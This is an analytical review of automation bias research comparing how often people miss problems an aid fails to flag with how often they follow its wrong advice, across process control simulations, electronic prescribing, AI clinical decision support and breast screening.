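The gap between 74% and 21% is too large to be due to chance, but several differences between the studies might explain it. Some students in the companion study met failures during training. *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the 88 students, adds that each of them had to pass a 45-minute test of manual diagnosis before taking part, which would have removed the weakest. Each rate also comes from a single wrong diagnosis, at least in the experiments that Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues describe in detail, and some wrong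 diagnoses are easier to spot than others.

This spread affects how the two errors rank. In the 2008 experiment, their rates were equal when both failures were new. If the commission rate had been 20%, as it was among students facing their first wrong diagnosis in the later experiment, the same omission rate would have been four times the commission rate. The ratio between the two errors in AutoCAMS varies, even among students at one university.

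### The first failure

People who use an aid that has always worked tend to cope worst with its first error, which researchers call a first-failure effect. The fall in omission errors from 80% to 22% among the warned students is one example. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues looks like another, with 20% of students following their first wrong diagnosis and 5% their second. This is weaker evidence than the first example, because only 11 students erred in total and a difference at least that large in either direction would arise about one time in 20 if the early failure had no effect.

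Five of 44 students erred after AFIRA had given 20 correct diagnoses, and six of 44 erred after it had given 5. This doesn't fit the common explanation that each correct answer makes people a little more trusting and a little less careful, which predicts more errors after the longer run. Most of the trust may have formed before the test, because AFIRA had also been right throughout the practice trials and students already rated it highly.

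One early failure by the aid affected students' checking for longer than it affected their reported trust. Their trust fell sharply and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Throughout those two hours, they opened 97% of the readings needed to test each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had experienced no failure. A trust questionnaire at the end of the session would not have shown most of this difference.

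Instructions seem to have less effect than experience. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, trained people on another simulated process control task. They varied the instructions to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others. After several routine faults, a fault occurred just as the diagnostic aid stopped working. Diagnosis and management of the fault both suffered, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. Mosier and Skitka's attempt to make airline pilots feel accountable was similarly disappointing.

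### Looking without taking it in

The AutoCAMS experiments suggest a third cause of commission errors, besides skipping the check and discounting its result. A person may open the right display and look at it without taking in what it shows.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened every necessary reading, but the other 11 had. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. This suggests that the students who followed it didn't notice that the readings contradicted it, since a student who noticed and still chose to believe AFIRA would probably have hesitated too.

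For the second experiment, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened them all, reported them correctly and accepted the diagnosis anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

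Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked, so poor memory in general is unlikely to explain the four in the second group.

The recall data may not show what the students saw, though. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow, which was much too low, had been normal, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied. They may have misread the display, or they may have read it correctly and remembered it wrongly after settling on the diagnosis, much as pilots recalled signs of fire that had never appeared. The timing data from the first experiment don't depend on memory, and they also suggest that most of these students never noticed the conflict. Still, the evidence for a third route to commission errors comes from about 15 students.

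If that is right, a rule that operators must open the relevant displays before acting would prevent fewer errors than one might hope. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who erred had already opened all the relevant displays. The proportion was five of 11 in the second experiment and about a fifth in the 2008 study. These shares are not strictly comparable, because the researchers revised their measures. In the 2012 work they separated readings that were essential to a diagnosis from those that were merely useful, and found that students gradually stopped opening the useful ones while still opening over 90% of the essential ones. Opening fewer displays in that case was a sensible way to save effort, but a score that counted every relevant reading would have made it look like complacency.

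### Missing advice against wrong advice

A fair ranking of the two failures has to account for how much people expected each one. In the 2008 experiment, the wrong diagnosis always came last, after two misses. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) point out that earlier comparisons of missing and incorrect advice confounded the type of failure with how much people expected it.

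They solved this by comparing only first failures. Two groups ran a process control simulation with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, one group stopped getting advice and the other got wrong advice. A third group never had the aid. Both failures were equally unexpected, so a difference between the two aided groups should reflect the kind of failure.

When the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. Both failures reversed these benefits to some degree. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. Wickens and colleagues conclude that wrong advice is the more serious failure and recommend that aids show when their confidence is lower. This would help only with errors the aid makes with low confidence.

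The two studies removed different things, so this result need not conflict with the tie in the 2008 experiment. When AFIRA missed a fault, the alarm was missing too, and a student could go on for minutes without knowing that anything was wrong. Wickens and colleagues studied decision advice, which they distinguish from alerts. Someone who notices that the advice is gone knows to diagnose the fault without help, so we would expect a slow but mostly correct answer rather than an omission error.

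Their result therefore supports only the claim that a wrong diagnosis does more damage than no diagnosis once people are working on a fault. It does not show that people follow wrong advice more often than they overlook a fault that triggers no alarm. The experiment also cannot show whether the same people are prone to both errors, because each participant encountered only one kind of failure.

### Wrong diagnoses in an alarm flood

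In a real plant, one fault can set off dozens of alarms. Ung (2025) studied these alarm floods in a detailed simulator of a chemical plant for a doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*. Operators facing an alarm flood are unlikely to miss that something is wrong, but they have difficulty finding the cause among the alarms. A diagnostic tool is therefore most useful for finding the cause, and its mistakes mainly create opportunities for commission errors.

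With a correct tool, the 20 participants in one of Ung's studies understood the state of the plant better and found the work less demanding, especially when the alarms alone did not make the cause clear. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the alarm list and more time looking at the plant's main performance figures and the tool's recommendations.

Another study, also with 20 participants, examined what happened when the tool misdiagnosed the fault. Accuracy fell, responses slowed, and participants understood the situation less well. Ung's participants said they trusted and relied on the tool less, yet they kept following its incorrect diagnoses. The Berlin students kept checking carefully as their trust recovered, so in both studies people's stated trust was not a good guide to what they did with the next diagnosis.

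## Electronic prescribing: a ranking that depends on the measure

None of the flight or process control experiments reported how often people made both kinds of error without an aid, but a 2017 experiment on electronic prescribing by Lyell and colleagues did. Hospital doctors often order medicines on a computer system, which can fail by giving no alert about a dangerous order or by giving one about a safe order. Lyell and colleagues tested students with both failures and with the alerts switched off.

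### One real error and one false alert per patient

The 120 participants were in the final two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each ordered medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated prescribing system. For each patient, the student read a short history and a list of medicines to order. Six lists had three medicines and the other three had eight. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, for instance because the dose was harmful or it interacted with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The researchers chose the other medicines to be clearly safe.

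Each student had one correct alert for each of three patients, one incorrect alert for each of another three, and no alerts for the remaining three. The correct alerts flagged the dangerous medicine, while the incorrect ones flagged a safe medicine on the same list instead. The students knew when the alerts were off and were advised in the instructions to use the drug reference to look for errors.

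An alert appeared once the student entered an order. To continue, the student had to remove the medicine or override the alert and give a reason. The instructions described the alerts as "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and told students always to check them against the drug reference. The alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. The researchers explained the experiment only at the end, so a student who overlooked a dangerous medicine could not find out during the experiment that the aid had missed it. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, an overlooked fault eventually became visible in the readings.

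Without alerts, students left the same safe medicine off the order in 24 of 324 scenarios, or 7%, the baseline for commission errors. A rough check using the paper's other error counts shows that they also left off 75 of about 920 other safe medicines in those scenarios, or 8%, so the medicine chosen for the false alert was not unusual. With incorrect support they left off about 6% of the other safe medicines, which suggests that a false alert affected only the medicine it named.

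### Which error comes first

The next table shows the four measures for the incorrect support totals. The baselines, raw rates and excess rates come from the paper. The relative risks and the shares of correct decisions lost are calculated from its aggregate figures.

| Measure | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 159/324 = 49.1% | 24/324 = 7.4% |
| Raw rate | 277/356 = 77.8% | 229/356 = 64.3% |
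| Excess rate | 28.7 points | 56.9 points |
| Relative risk | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Share of correct decisions lost | 56% | 61% |

Omission errors have the higher raw rate, but commission errors have twice the excess rate and a much higher relative risk. The two types of error are nearly equal in the share of correct decisions lost. All four measures come from the same students and scenarios.

At the raw rates, a pharmacist should expect to find the dangerous medicine still there in 78 of 100 orders with a missing alert, and a safe medicine missing from 64 of 100 orders with a false alert. The excess rates matter more to a hospital comparing the faulty system with no system. For every 100 failures of each type, false alerts add 57 wrong decisions and missing alerts add 29.

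Relative risk is useful for investigating a single mistake. If a student has dropped a safe medicine after a false alert, the chance that the alert caused the mistake is about 88% (1 − 1/8.7). If a student has missed a dangerous medicine, the chance that the system's failure to alert caused the mistake is only about 37%. Both figures assume that a faulty aid never prevents the error it usually encourages.

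Omission and commission errors are too close to rank by the share of correct decisions lost, which measures how readily people give up a sound judgement. If we treat the scenarios as independent, the 95% intervals are about 46% to 65% for omission errors and 56% to 67% for commission errors. The true intervals would differ somewhat because each student contributed several scenarios.

The paper reports "28.7% more" omission errors and "56.9% more" commission errors, but these figures are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, omission errors rose by 59% and commission errors became almost nine times as common.

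Correct alerts cut the omission rate from 49% to 8%, while the rate of dropping the safe medicine hardly changed, at 5%. Adding the two errors gives 0.56 errors per scenario without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with incorrect ones. At these rates, the system would stop reducing errors if about one scenario in three had the double failure. The flight and process control aids reached that point at about one failure in five. The prescribing system could fail more often before reaching it because students caught only half of the dangerous medicines without alerts. This calculation treats the two errors as equally harmful, which they may not be.

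### Long lists and interruptions

The researchers expected more errors in complex scenarios and after interruptions. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts that might make one of them unsafe, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex scenarios had eight medicines and nine such facts. The interrupted scenarios were as short as the simple ones, but a task appeared while the student was looking at drug information. The student had to find and remember three facts and calculate a dose before continuing. The researchers excluded scenarios in which the student never triggered the interruption, so the totals above are slightly under 360.

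| Scenario | Omission errors: baseline, raw rate | Commission errors: baseline, raw rate | Share lost: omission, commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 45.8%, 79.2% | 3.3%, 69.2% | 62%, 68% |
| Short list, interrupted | 54.8%, 79.3% | 6.0%, 59.5% | 54%, 57% |
| Long list | 48.3%, 75.0% | 12.5%, 64.2% | 52%, 59% |

With incorrect support, omission errors were more frequent than commission errors in all three kinds of scenario, by 10, 20 and 11 percentage points. Only the 20-point difference, in the interrupted scenarios, was statistically significant. The researchers had planned their sample to detect differences of 25 points or more, so the lack of significance in the other two is only weak evidence that the errors were equally common. The gap was larger in the interrupted scenarios because the commission rate was lower there, though that drop could be due to chance. The omission rate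 was practically the same with and without interruptions.

Relative risk is again unstable because the baselines are so small. For commission errors, it is about 21 for short lists, 10 for interrupted ones and 5 for long ones, although the raw rates differ by no more than ten percentage points.

Neither interruptions nor complexity significantly changed the rate of either error when the alerts were wrong. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the interruptions did little harm because students had plenty of time to recall what they had been doing and could see their half-finished orders on the screen. A ward doctor with several competing tasks might not recover so easily.

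The researchers suggest that they found no effect of complexity because the long scenarios may not have been hard enough compared with the short ones. Students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both. But in a later paper on the same experiment, the researchers report that students found the long scenarios significantly more demanding. In that paper, they suggest that even the short scenarios may have been complex enough to produce automation bias, in which case adding more medicines would change little. Goddard and colleagues also found no effect of difficulty on commission errors in an experiment with general practitioners.

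The only significant effect of complexity was that, without alerts, students left off the safe medicine more often when the list was long (12.5% against 3.3%). The excess rate for commission errors therefore fell from 66 points on short lists to 52 on long ones, a drop of borderline statistical significance. A reader might conclude from the excess rates that false alerts do less damage on long lists, even though the raw rates show little effect of complexity.

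### Students who checked and students who did not

The prescribing system recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed these records for the scenarios without interruptions. In the next table, an error means failing to notice that a medicine was dangerous or dropping a safe medicine after a false alert.

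| Situation | Opened the relevant page | Error rate if opened | Error rate if not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, alerts off | 113 of 240 (47%) | 35% | 57% |
| Dangerous medicine, correct alert | 106 of 240 (44%) | 8% | 9% |
| Dangerous medicine, no alert from an active system | 37 of 240 (15%) | 46% | 83% |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 111 of 227 (49%) | 46% | 83% |

Students looked up a dangerous medicine about as often with a correct alert as with the system off. When the system was on but gave no alert, they looked it up only a third as often. They seem to have come to treat the alert as the cue to check, and mostly did not check without one.

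The last two rows offer an explanation for the higher raw rate of omission errors. Omission and commission errors were equally common among students who opened the relevant page (46% for each) and among those who did not (83% for each). The exact match is a coincidence, but it means that the whole gap between the raw rates, 77% for omission and 65% for commission, corresponds to a difference in how often students opened the page. They opened it more often when there was a false alert, which drew their attention to the medicine.

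About a third of the commission errors (51 of 147) came from students who had opened a page that contradicted the alert, while only 17 of the 185 omission errors came from students who had opened the page they needed. Requiring students to open the relevant page would therefore leave more commission errors than omission errors, if students who were made to look read no more carefully than those who chose to. In AutoCAMS, too, many people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings.

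Less checking explains only part of the rise in omission errors. If students had opened the relevant page 15% of the time but otherwise erred at the same rates as without alerts, their omission rate would have risen from 47% to about 54%, not to the 77% that occurred. Students who never opened the page must also have made less use of what they already knew or could read in the patient's history. An analysis of mental effort in the same experiment is consistent with this, since students who made omission errors reported lower cognitive load than those who did not. The researchers found no such difference for commission errors.

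The raw commission rate is also slightly too high. According to the records, the false alert never appeared in 13 of the 240 scenarios, presumably because the student never entered an order for the safe medicine. Both papers report that 80 students prescribed it, so the 2017 paper must have counted all 13 as commission errors. Leaving them out lowers the raw rate in these scenarios from 67% to 65%. The excess rate needs no correction, because the baseline already includes students who leave a medicine off without any alert.

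Viewing time was related to both errors, though not strongly. In scenarios where students opened the reference, those who made an omission error spent an estimated 25% of their time on it, compared with 28% for those who did not. When the support was incorrect, the estimates were 24% for students who made a commission error and 30% for those who did not. The measure counts time on any medicine's page, so a high percentage could include time spent reading about the wrong drug.

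Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when the list had eight medicines (20%) than when it had three (34%). But they took about twice as long over the eight-medicine scenarios, so they read the reference for roughly a minute in both cases, which left less time for each medicine on the longer list.

Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely causes errors. But their records need the same caution as the AutoCAMS click log, since some students may have opened the page because they had already half noticed the problem. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on the two errors, because students could make both in the same scenario.

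### Would doctors on a ward make the same errors?

Putting both failures in one scenario may have raised the omission rate. Every list had exactly one dangerous medicine, and a student who noticed this might have stopped looking after a false alert, believing that the system had found the problem. Students made 277 omission errors and 229 commission errors in 356 scenarios, so at least 150 scenarios must have contained both. An experiment in which some scenarios had only an error the system missed and others had only a false alert could test whether one failure makes the other worse.

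The high baseline for omission errors is a bigger limitation. The students missed half of the dangerous medicines when unaided, and most of them rated their own knowledge of medicines as no better than fair. Experienced doctors would presumably miss fewer. If they missed 10% unaided but still lost 56% of their correct decisions when the aid gave no alert, their raw omission rate would be about 60%, slightly below the students' commission rate of 64%. Experience could therefore reverse the ranking by raw rate even if the aid affected people just as strongly. It might also change the share of correct decisions lost, for either error.

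The task probably made commission errors easy too. The students were told to handle any error by not prescribing the medicine, and removing it took less effort than giving a reason to override the alert. No real patient went without treatment if a student was wrong. In practice, how hard an alert is to override can affect patients' care. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in almost all of them. But in one study, an alert that doctors could hardly override delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

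Doctors at work override up to 90% of alerts about drug interactions, partly because so many are false, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 6,551 overrides of 7,098 such alerts (92%) at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors did not override the other 547. If half of all the alerts were false, doctors accepted at most 547 of 3,549 false alerts (about 15%), far below the students' 64%.

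Doctors can override an alert and still follow its advice, though. At the Saudi hospital, doctors' two most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). A doctor who reduces a dose because of a false alert has followed wrong advice, yet the hospital records this as an override. The override counts make it doubtful that 64% is typical of hospital practice, but they do not show the true rate of commission errors.

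### Prescribing with AI advice

Some newer systems use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to check prescriptions. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists review 213 prescriptions from a Chinese hospital. One reviewed each prescription unaided and the other reviewed it with the model's warnings. Senior pharmacists judged 62 prescriptions inappropriate. The unaided reviews missed 28 of these (45%), and the aided reviews missed one.

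The model had flagged all 62, so the study could not show omission errors caused by the aid, but it could show commission errors because the model also flagged 15 appropriate prescriptions. With the model's help, the pharmacists wrongly rejected five of the 151 appropriate prescriptions, compared with nine without it, so they followed at most five of the 15 false flags, or a third. Each warning came with supporting text from the drug's package insert, which may have made false warnings easier to spot. Two pharmacists are too few to support a general rate.

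In a larger primary care trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised a red alert about the information a clinician had recorded. They rated 92% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts considered only 28% of the clinicians' decisions justified. Failing to act fully on good advice was evidently a bigger problem than following bad advice. However, a commission rate cannot be calculated from these totals because they combine responses to good and bad alerts. The sample also includes only cases with alerts, so it cannot show problems that the model missed.

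*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison in the student experiment. In it, 259 American clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, in written cases based on real hospital records. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own standard treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. An AI model scored how likely each cause was.

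Clinicians made an omission error when they did not treat a cause that the model had wrongly scored as unlikely, and a commission error when they treated a cause that it had wrongly scored as likely. In the student experiment, following a false alert meant withholding a medicine, whereas here it meant giving one.

Each clinician first treated three patients without the model. For later patients, some clinicians saw all of its predictions. For the other clinicians, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. They also withheld a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect filter, so about one in nine of the withheld predictions was correct. The table gives the error rates for the predictions this filter selected.

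| What the clinician saw | Needed treatment left out | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 42% | 41% |

With the predictions on display, commission errors rank first on every measure: raw rates (55% against 41%), excess rates (15 points against 10), relative risks (about 1.4 against 1.3) and shares of correct decisions lost (25% against about 14%). The ranking stays the same because the two baselines are fairly close, unlike the students' 49% and 7%. However, the 95% interval for unneeded treatments runs from 28% to 79%, so the order is uncertain. The baseline cases also always came first, so practice or fatigue might have affected the comparison.

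When clinicians were shown that the model had withheld a prediction, they chose unneeded treatments about as often as at baseline, but they left out needed ones about as often as when the model wrongly scored a condition as unlikely. Before starting, they had confirmed that a withheld prediction did not mean the model had predicted the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read it that way, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily.

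In Wickens and colleagues' process control experiment, missing advice mainly slowed people down. But that aid stopped giving advice altogether, while Jabbour's clinicians still had scores for the other conditions and could settle on one of those. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work and by 2 points among those who had. Those who had used one also included more physicians and older clinicians, so familiarity with such aids may not explain the difference.

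## Breast screening: missing prompts and false prompts

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines each woman's mammograms, usually four images, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. The women have no symptoms and few have cancer. An early cancer may show only as a faint shadow or a few specks of calcium, so even a careful reader can overlook one. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches the same images and puts a mark, or prompt, on each area that might be a cancer. Readers should examine the images first and then look again at every prompted area.

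Older computer-aided detection (CAD) software only marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. An omission error here therefore means not recalling a woman whose cancer the software left unmarked, and a commission error means recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt. The software can also miss a cancer and mark something harmless elsewhere in the same images.

### Twenty readers with prompts and nineteen without

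*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied what readers do when the software misses a cancer. The software, R2 ImageChecker, had marked about 90% of cancers in an earlier evaluation but also put about two prompts on each woman's images. The researchers chose 60 women's mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, a far higher proportion than in real screening. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place in 11 and marked nothing in the other 9.

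Twenty readers from three British screening centres examined the films with the prompts. They had all used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers. Nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Ten answered a questionnaire afterwards, and four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

The 20 readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cases were just very hard, the researchers added an unplanned comparison in which 19 different readers examined the same films without prompts. Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the first group had 12 radiologists while the second had six.

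| Films | Correct without prompts | Correct with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cancers with no prompt | 46% | 21% |
| 11 cancers with prompts only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| 10 cancers with a correct prompt | 90% | 81% |
| 12 healthy women with false prompts | 87% | 92% |
| 18 healthy women with no prompt | 88% | 94% |

For cancers with no prompt, the omission rate was 79% with the software and 54% without it, so the excess rate was 25 points and the share of correct decisions lost was 54%. When the software marked the wrong place, the excess rate was 13 points and the share lost was 20%. False prompts did not increase recalls of healthy women. Readers recalled 8% of the healthy women whose films had false prompts, while other readers who saw the same films without prompts recalled 13%. That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that false prompts help. Omission errors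 rank first on all four measures here, whereas commission errors had the higher excess rate in the prescribing experiment.

Readers with prompts detected 21% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for readers without prompts, but only about 9 of those 25 points seem specific to the missing prompt. Readers with prompts recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. The software may have made them more reluctant to recall anyone, or they may have been stricter readers to begin with. In the four rows other than the unmarked cancers, their odds of recalling a woman (recalls divided by non-recalls) were roughly half those of readers without prompts. Halving the odds for the unmarked cancers too would lower detection from 46% to about 30%, still about 9 points above the actual 21%.

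Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded that six were probably invisible on the films. When these six are excluded, detection of unmarked cancers fell from 54% without the aid to 33% with it, and detection of wrongly marked cancers fell from 67% to 55%. Both differences are statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers remain.

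The percentages before and after this correction imply that readers without prompts recalled the four invisible, unmarked cancers about a third of the time, and readers with prompts only about 5% of the time. Either these cancers were faintly visible, or the readers who recalled the women were reacting to some harmless feature and were right by luck. About half of the original 25-point gap comes from these four cases.

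### The same readers with and without prompts

The earlier trial allows a better comparison, because its 50 readers each examined the films of 180 women twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. On average, the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy women they recalled by mistake.

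Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which these readers had marked each area of interest and rated how suspicious it looked. They entered 2,889 forms for 59 of the cancer cases into a database, which let them compare how often readers marked a given area with and without a visible prompt on it.

A false prompt raised the probability that a reader would mark the area by 12.3 percentage points. A correct prompt on a cancer raised it by only 2.8 points, presumably because readers had already noticed most of those cancers.

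A reader can mark an area and still rate it as probably harmless, so marking alone is not a commission error. The probability that readers rated a falsely prompted area as suspicious rose by 4.9 points. The other 7.4 points of the increase in marking were low ratings, so in most cases the prompt led readers to look at an area and dismiss it.

Missing prompts had a similar-sized effect. When readers used the software, they were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark a cancer that had no correct prompt and 3.7 percentage points less likely to rate it as suspicious. For single areas, false prompts therefore did at least as much harm as missing ones, and the 2004 result on healthy films does not prove that readers ignore false prompts.

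The extra suspicion does not seem to have led to more wrong recalls. In 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer, the reader had picked out a harmless area instead of the cancer, and this happened 196 times with prompts and 196 times without. The 2008 analysis covers only women with cancer, so it can't show whether false prompts on healthy women's films led to needless recalls, but the trial as a whole found no significant increase in needless recalls.

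### Which readers the prompts helped

The average effect of prompts can be near zero even if they help some readers and hurt others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such differences in the same trial. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the proportion of readers who missed it without prompts. They measured a reader's skill as the proportion of women with cancer the reader recalled minus the proportion of healthy women the reader recalled. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

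The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance of a recall for each combination of skill and difficulty. With prompts, this chance rose by 1.6 percentage points when the 44 less skilled readers judged the 45 easier cancers, and fell by 14.5 points when the six most skilled readers judged the 15 difficult ones. That amounts to roughly 32 more correct decisions out of almost 2,000 for the less skilled readers and 13 fewer out of 90 for the most skilled.

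There are two reasons to treat the surprising loss among the best readers with caution. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, which makes chance patterns look more certain than they are. They also identified the six most skilled readers by their results without prompts. Some of them had probably been lucky in that session and would have done worse the next time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that such luck mattered much, because a reader's skill score was only weakly related to how many cancers the reader recalled.

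The 2008 analysis largely avoids the luck problem because it averaged each reader's skill over both sessions. It also estimated a loss among the top 10–20% of readers on moderately difficult cancers that the software had marked correctly. If that loss is real, the best readers' errors can't all come from trusting the absence of a prompt.

### Is every such miss over-reliance?

In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues object to explaining these misses as complacency or over-reliance. Both words suggest that readers trusted the software too much, and that training them to trust it less would solve the problem. The paper describes several other ways software could cause a reader to miss a cancer.

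False prompts can cause problems even when radiologists don't follow them. Radiologists tend to look for an explanation of each prompt, which takes time and attention away from the rest of the film. They might also dismiss a correct prompt because it sits among several obviously false ones.

Another possibility is that readers demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose films have no prompt. A screening programme can handle only a limited number of recalls, so readers may do this, perhaps without realising it, to offset any extra recalls that prompts cause. That would fit the lower recall rates throughout the 2004 table.

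Readers may also treat a missing prompt as evidence that a doubtful area is harmless. The software's designers did not intend this, but it has some justification, because the absence of prompts was stronger evidence than their presence. A typical set of 60 films in the trial came from about 20 women with cancer and 40 without. The software put no prompts on the films of one or two of the women with cancer and between six and 11 of the healthy women. Using the middle of each range, a film with no prompt had about a third of the average odds of cancer, while a film with at least one prompt had only about 1.2 times the average odds.

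So readers had good reason to be somewhat less suspicious of films without prompts. Whether they went too far depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman, which can't be determined from recall decisions alone. The remedy depends on the cause of the excess omissions, even though their rate is the same whatever the cause. Making readers record a provisional decision before they see the prompts might stop them from ending their search early. It would help less with readers who have become stricter about borderline areas, and the added work could make time pressure worse.

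### Do readers make the same errors with current AI?

Current AI systems still miss cancers and mark the wrong places. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 cancers that doctors had found between screening rounds. On the earlier images, the AI had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. Misses are much rarer among the cancers that screening detects. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, only 1.8% of these cancers were in the 70% of examinations to which the AI gave the lowest risk scores.

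*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reviews several large trials of screening with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were almost equal. These results favor AI overall, but they don't separate how readers respond to the AI's misses from how they respond to its false alarms. Readers using AI could find more cancers in total and still miss more of the cancers the AI misses than they would without it.

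Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the effects of missing prompts and false prompts separately. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI system. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and put false prompts on the mammograms of healthy women in another 14. Readers recalled a median of 71% (10 of 14) of the women whose cancers the AI missed when they read without it, and 39% (between five and six) when they read with it. For the healthy women with false prompts, the median proportion of correct decisions rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it.

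The next table converts these medians into error rates, so the results are approximate.

| Measure | Cancers the AI missed | Healthy women with false prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29% | 79% |
| Raw rate | 61% | 61% |
| Excess rate | 32 points | −18 points |
| Relative risk | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of correct decisions lost | 45% | None |

Compared with baseline, the AI roughly doubled readers' errors on the cancers it missed, while readers made fewer errors on the healthy women it falsely marked. The raw rates of the two errors were similar. The 2004 study found the same pattern, but here the same readers took part in both conditions.

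A false prompt should not make a healthy film look healthier. The readers may have improved on healthy women because the test had made them too suspicious at first. About two thirds of the cases were cancers, and readers tend to recall more women in such tests than at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that radiologists in a test with many cancers detected more cancers and recalled many more healthy women than the original screening readers had. With AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%.

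The scores on the prompts may have helped too. Lunit rates each area's suspicion from 0 to 100, and the researchers displayed every prompt that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's films with three false prompts, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area for recall without the AI, but only two did so with it. A reader could reasonably take a score of 10 to mean that the area was probably harmless. The score would then be fairly good advice, even though the study counts the prompt as a false alarm.

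A general reluctance to recall women could explain part of both changes, as it could in 2004. The session with AI always came second, so the readers may also have become less willing to recall women for reasons unrelated to the AI. Their odds of recalling the healthy women whom the AI falsely marked were about 0.4 times as high with the AI as without it. The same change in odds would reduce detection of the cancers the AI missed from 71% to about 50%. Detection fell a further 11 points, and that drop may be specific to the AI's misses.

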